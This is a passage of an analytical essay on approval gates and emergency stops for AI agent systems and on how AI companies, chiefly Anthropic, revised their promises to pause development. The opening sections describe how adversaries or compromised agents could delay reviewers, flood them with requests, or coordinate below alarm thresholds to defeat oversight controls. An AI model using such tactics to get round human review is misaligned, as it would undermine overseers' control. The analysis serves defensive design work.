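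An adversary may be able to delay reviewers deliberately, although the discussion so far has assumed that delays are accidental. For instance, the adversary could interfere with notifications, choose a time when nobody is at work, or bury one request among more than reviewers can answer in time.

Under a fail-open rule, an action goes ahead if the reviewer doesn't answer in time, so an attacker only has to delay the answer. A thief in a café can exploit the same rule in a browser by blocking its query about whether a stolen certificate has been revoked. A shorter time limit makes the gate more convenient for honest users, but it also makes the gate easier to defeat because the attacker doesn't have to block the answer for as long.

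Under a fail-closed rule, the same delay stops legitimate work. This is usually the smaller harm, but it may be all a competitor or an extortionist wants. An adversary can also delay the reviewer to force the system into a limited fallback. For example, if the fallback answers customers from an old copy of the database, an adversary might prefer that the system use that copy.

In the fail-closed case that Sato discusses, nothing may change while a request is pending, so anybody who can trigger a request can freeze the object it concerns. Sato's draft therefore requires limits on how often one agent session can ask for a human decision, and recommends watching for agents that ask unusually often.

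A rule meant to protect reviewers creates another opening for adversaries. In one of the draft's examples, a manager approves 40 purchases in quick succession, and the time spent on each falls from 45 seconds to under three. The software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes so that the manager can rest. An adversary could send a burst of trivial requests to force this break when an urgent approval is needed.

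The draft has two defences. A second reviewer must be available during the break, and if more than 40% of the tiring requests in the last 15 minutes came from one agent session, the software raises an alarm instead of imposing the break. But the alarm leaves a tired reviewer at work, which may suit an adversary who wants a bad request approved. Several compromised agents could also work together and each stay below 40%. Having a second reviewer is probably the better protection, because it doesn't depend on guessing why the first one is tired.

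Emergency stops raise the same problem for a whole system. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents with different owners trade and work together under rules recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A monitor freezes any task that departs too far from its expected behaviour, for example by using its tools too many times. Three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. An adversary who can provoke three freezes that quickly can therefore halt the work of every agent the stop covers, including those that did nothing unusual.

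A fixed count also becomes easier to reach as a system grows. Suppose that false alarms freeze one task every two hours on average, at random. The chance of three or more in a given 20-minute period is then about 0.07%. If the system grows tenfold and the rule stays the same, the average rises to 1.67 freezes per period, and the chance becomes

$$1 - e^{-1.67}\left(1 + 1.67 + \frac{1.67^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.23.$$

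The larger system would often stop without any adversary, and an adversary would often need to provoke only one or two more freezes to stop it. Counting freezes as a share of running tasks would remove the effect of system size, but a slow attack on a few important tasks might then go unnoticed.

AgentCity also sets time limits for people. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a backup group, and if that group doesn't answer either, the task fails. The system can then assign the task to different software, up to three times by default. This is close to Amazon's advice and avoids an endless wait for review. But according to the design's list of state changes, a frozen task can leave that state only after a human panel rules on it.

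Software checks have a time limit too. Before a task runs, the system confirms that the program is the one its owner registered. If no confirmation arrives within two seconds, it treats the program as a mismatch and blocks the task. Ruan and Zhang say this prevents attacks that stall the system by delaying the reply. It does, but an adversary who can delay the reply past two seconds can still stop the task. In the published procedure, the program's owner also loses part of a deposit after a mismatch, so an honest owner might lose money because of someone else's attack.

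Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment leaves out denial-of-service attacks, so it won't measure how often adversaries would force such stops. Repeated stops could also do lasting damage to the control, because an owner who has lost several days' work to false emergencies may raise the threshold or let frozen tasks resume automatically. The adversary would then have a fail-open rule to exploit.

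## Do company promises to pause AI development follow the same pattern?

Company promises to pause follow the pattern only partly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. The promise could have held up work indefinitely, as a stalled gate can. But Anthropic removed it before any long pause had happened, mainly, it said, because rivals might carry on regardless. The rules that replaced the promise are better explained by that reason than by a dislike of open-ended waiting, though they don't rule out commercial motives.

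### A gate that waits for research

A developer making this kind of promise says it will not train or release a model above some level of ability until it has certain safeguards. The rule is fail-closed, like the approval gate on the customer database. But while the engineer on Friday needs a reviewer to come back to the office, the developer may need a scientific result that nobody has yet, and appointing a deputy wouldn't provide it.

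Anthropic (2026) gives an example in its explanation of the February change. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND says meeting it is "currently not possible" and expects that doing so will require help from national security agencies. If a company paused training until it met SL5, it could not end the pause by its own efforts.

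### What Anthropic promised, and how the promise changed

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by AI. The policy matched levels of ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could help make a biological weapon would need ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment as pausing scaling or delaying deployment "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required procedures.

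Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. An outsider could therefore work out what would end a pause at ASL-3, but nobody could for the higher levels.

The promise seems to have worked at ASL-3. Anthropic built filters that block weapons-related content and turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. It says the policy led it to build them faster. This suggests that requiring safeguards can speed up their development when the company knows how to build them.

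Anthropic revised the policy several times, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records changes in both directions.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for models that significantly advance AI research | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; the ability to replicate and survive independently leads to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
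| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, in some cases with outside review | The promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

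The early changes affected the tests and the safeguards but kept the consequence of failing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic said the weapons threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from stolen models. That is plausible, but the timing shows how a company can keep its commitment to pause while making the conditions for proceeding easier to meet.

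By early 2026 the next threshold was close. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which undermined a claim that they were safe but didn't prove them dangerous. Slower studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, a company might find the higher safeguards impossible to implement alone.

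Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, gives most weight to what rivals do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it. If five companies would each prefer a general pause but each reasons that pausing alone would achieve little, all five continue. Anthropic answers that third parties should govern all the leading developers. Until that happens, it recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

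The new policy keeps two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

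Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. The second is also hard to trigger. Suppose four rivals are about to build such a model, and each has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If the chances are independent, all four can do so with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41,$$

and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each of them. In April it clarified that it might pause in other cases too. Version 3.4 promises only that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

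Anthropic now publishes safety goals for its own work, many with dates. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method that matched the combined efforts of outside testers at finding ways past its weapons filters. The target was 1 January 2027, and the company reports finishing on 6 October 2026. Missing one of these dates doesn't stop training, whereas the old promise could stop it but had no date.

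### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also contains an open-ended halt. If a model reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

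Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and it included no comparable list of conditions.

The wording matters most when nobody is sure what a rival is doing. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm the rival's behaviour before relaxing anything, so the strict requirement stays in force while there is doubt. Anthropic can continue in the same situation, because its new policy requires a delay only once it has clear or strong evidence. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify which applies.

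Anthropic's 2025 version already had an exception similar to OpenAI's. A footnote allowed the company to consider lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. So rivals alone can't explain why Anthropic needed a full rewrite, since it could have kept the promise and used the exception only if it had to.

### The critics and Anthropic's defence

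A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it is not a safe AI company. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center's own charges include that Anthropic dropped its pause commitments and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

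Anthropic did weaken the pledge, and it says plainly in version 3.0 that it can't commit to the stricter measures alone. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the day it took effect. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), but they include people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the number shows broad distrust of Anthropic rather than broad support for restoring the pause promise.

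Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei concedes "many mistakes" but argues that the company's record supports its approach of leading the field and drawing rivals towards better practices. He wants the industry to slow down but considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also makes another promise to pause, which depends only on the company's own belief: Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

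### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The risk of an unlimited pause clearly mattered to Anthropic, which wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where it might be unable to meet the requirements. If that was the reason, Anthropic removed the pause commitment in anticipation of a stall, much as browser makers let connections proceed because they expected certificate servers to fail.

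But both of the delays Anthropic still promises are open-ended too. If it had objected mainly to waiting indefinitely, it would have had reason to put a time limit on them. Instead, it made them depend on what rivals do, which suggests that it minds an endless pause much less when competitors are behind or equally careful. This is the best evidence for the rivals explanation, though a company risks little by promising a delay it doesn't expect to have to carry out.

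Thresholds that are hard to measure resemble false alarms, since an ambiguous test can stop a harmless model. Anthropic has struggled to define its threshold for automated AI research. The version from July 2026 counts a doubling of the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and a year at double the rate would bring

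$$9^2 = 81.$$

The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not just from more staff or computers. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That is a good reason to revise a test, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of failing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which still uses the threshold, told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met it. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. According to a document dated the day before, its newest model had probably not met the threshold. The finding could have forced a pause under the old promise unless the required safeguards were ready. Under the new policy, it leads to security work, closer monitoring and outside review, and to a pause only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds.

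Commercial motives are the hardest to separate from the rest. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals, so a company worried about safety and one worried about sales would both object to it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, which shows how much money was at stake, but it took place nine months after the rewrite, so it doesn't show why the company acted.

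Broken pledges on military use are more informative. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Such bans don't depend on an ambiguous scientific threshold or stall a training run. Companies evidently drop pledges that turn away business or government partners even when keeping them wouldn't stall development, although rivals' willingness to take the work may have played a part here too.

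Internal records could help separate the explanations. If Anthropic's forecasts in early 2026 showed that the next threshold would trigger a pause of unknown length, and its board would have accepted a three-month pause, the risk of an open-ended stall would look like the decisive reason. If the board rejected even a short pause unless rivals joined, competition would look decisive. Evidence that investors or large customers had asked for the change would suggest commercial pressure. Anthropic's support for a law that binds every developer, even one that hurt its own business, would also be informative. Amodei now proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which fits the competition explanation, but the Center for AI Safety's charge about lobbying counts against it.

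### A lock whose owner has the key

Whatever the reason, the promise was easy to drop. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who oversee the company's mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The company that would lose money during a pause could therefore rewrite the rule that required one. A factory mechanic's padlock lasts partly because the manager who wants the machine running does not hold the key.

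A company can also pause without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors apparently don't mind a short delay, but this is little evidence of how they would react to an indefinite one.

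"At least six weeks" sets no maximum. If the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between training without it and waiting longer while its rivals continue. The 2023 promise was supposed to settle that choice in advance.
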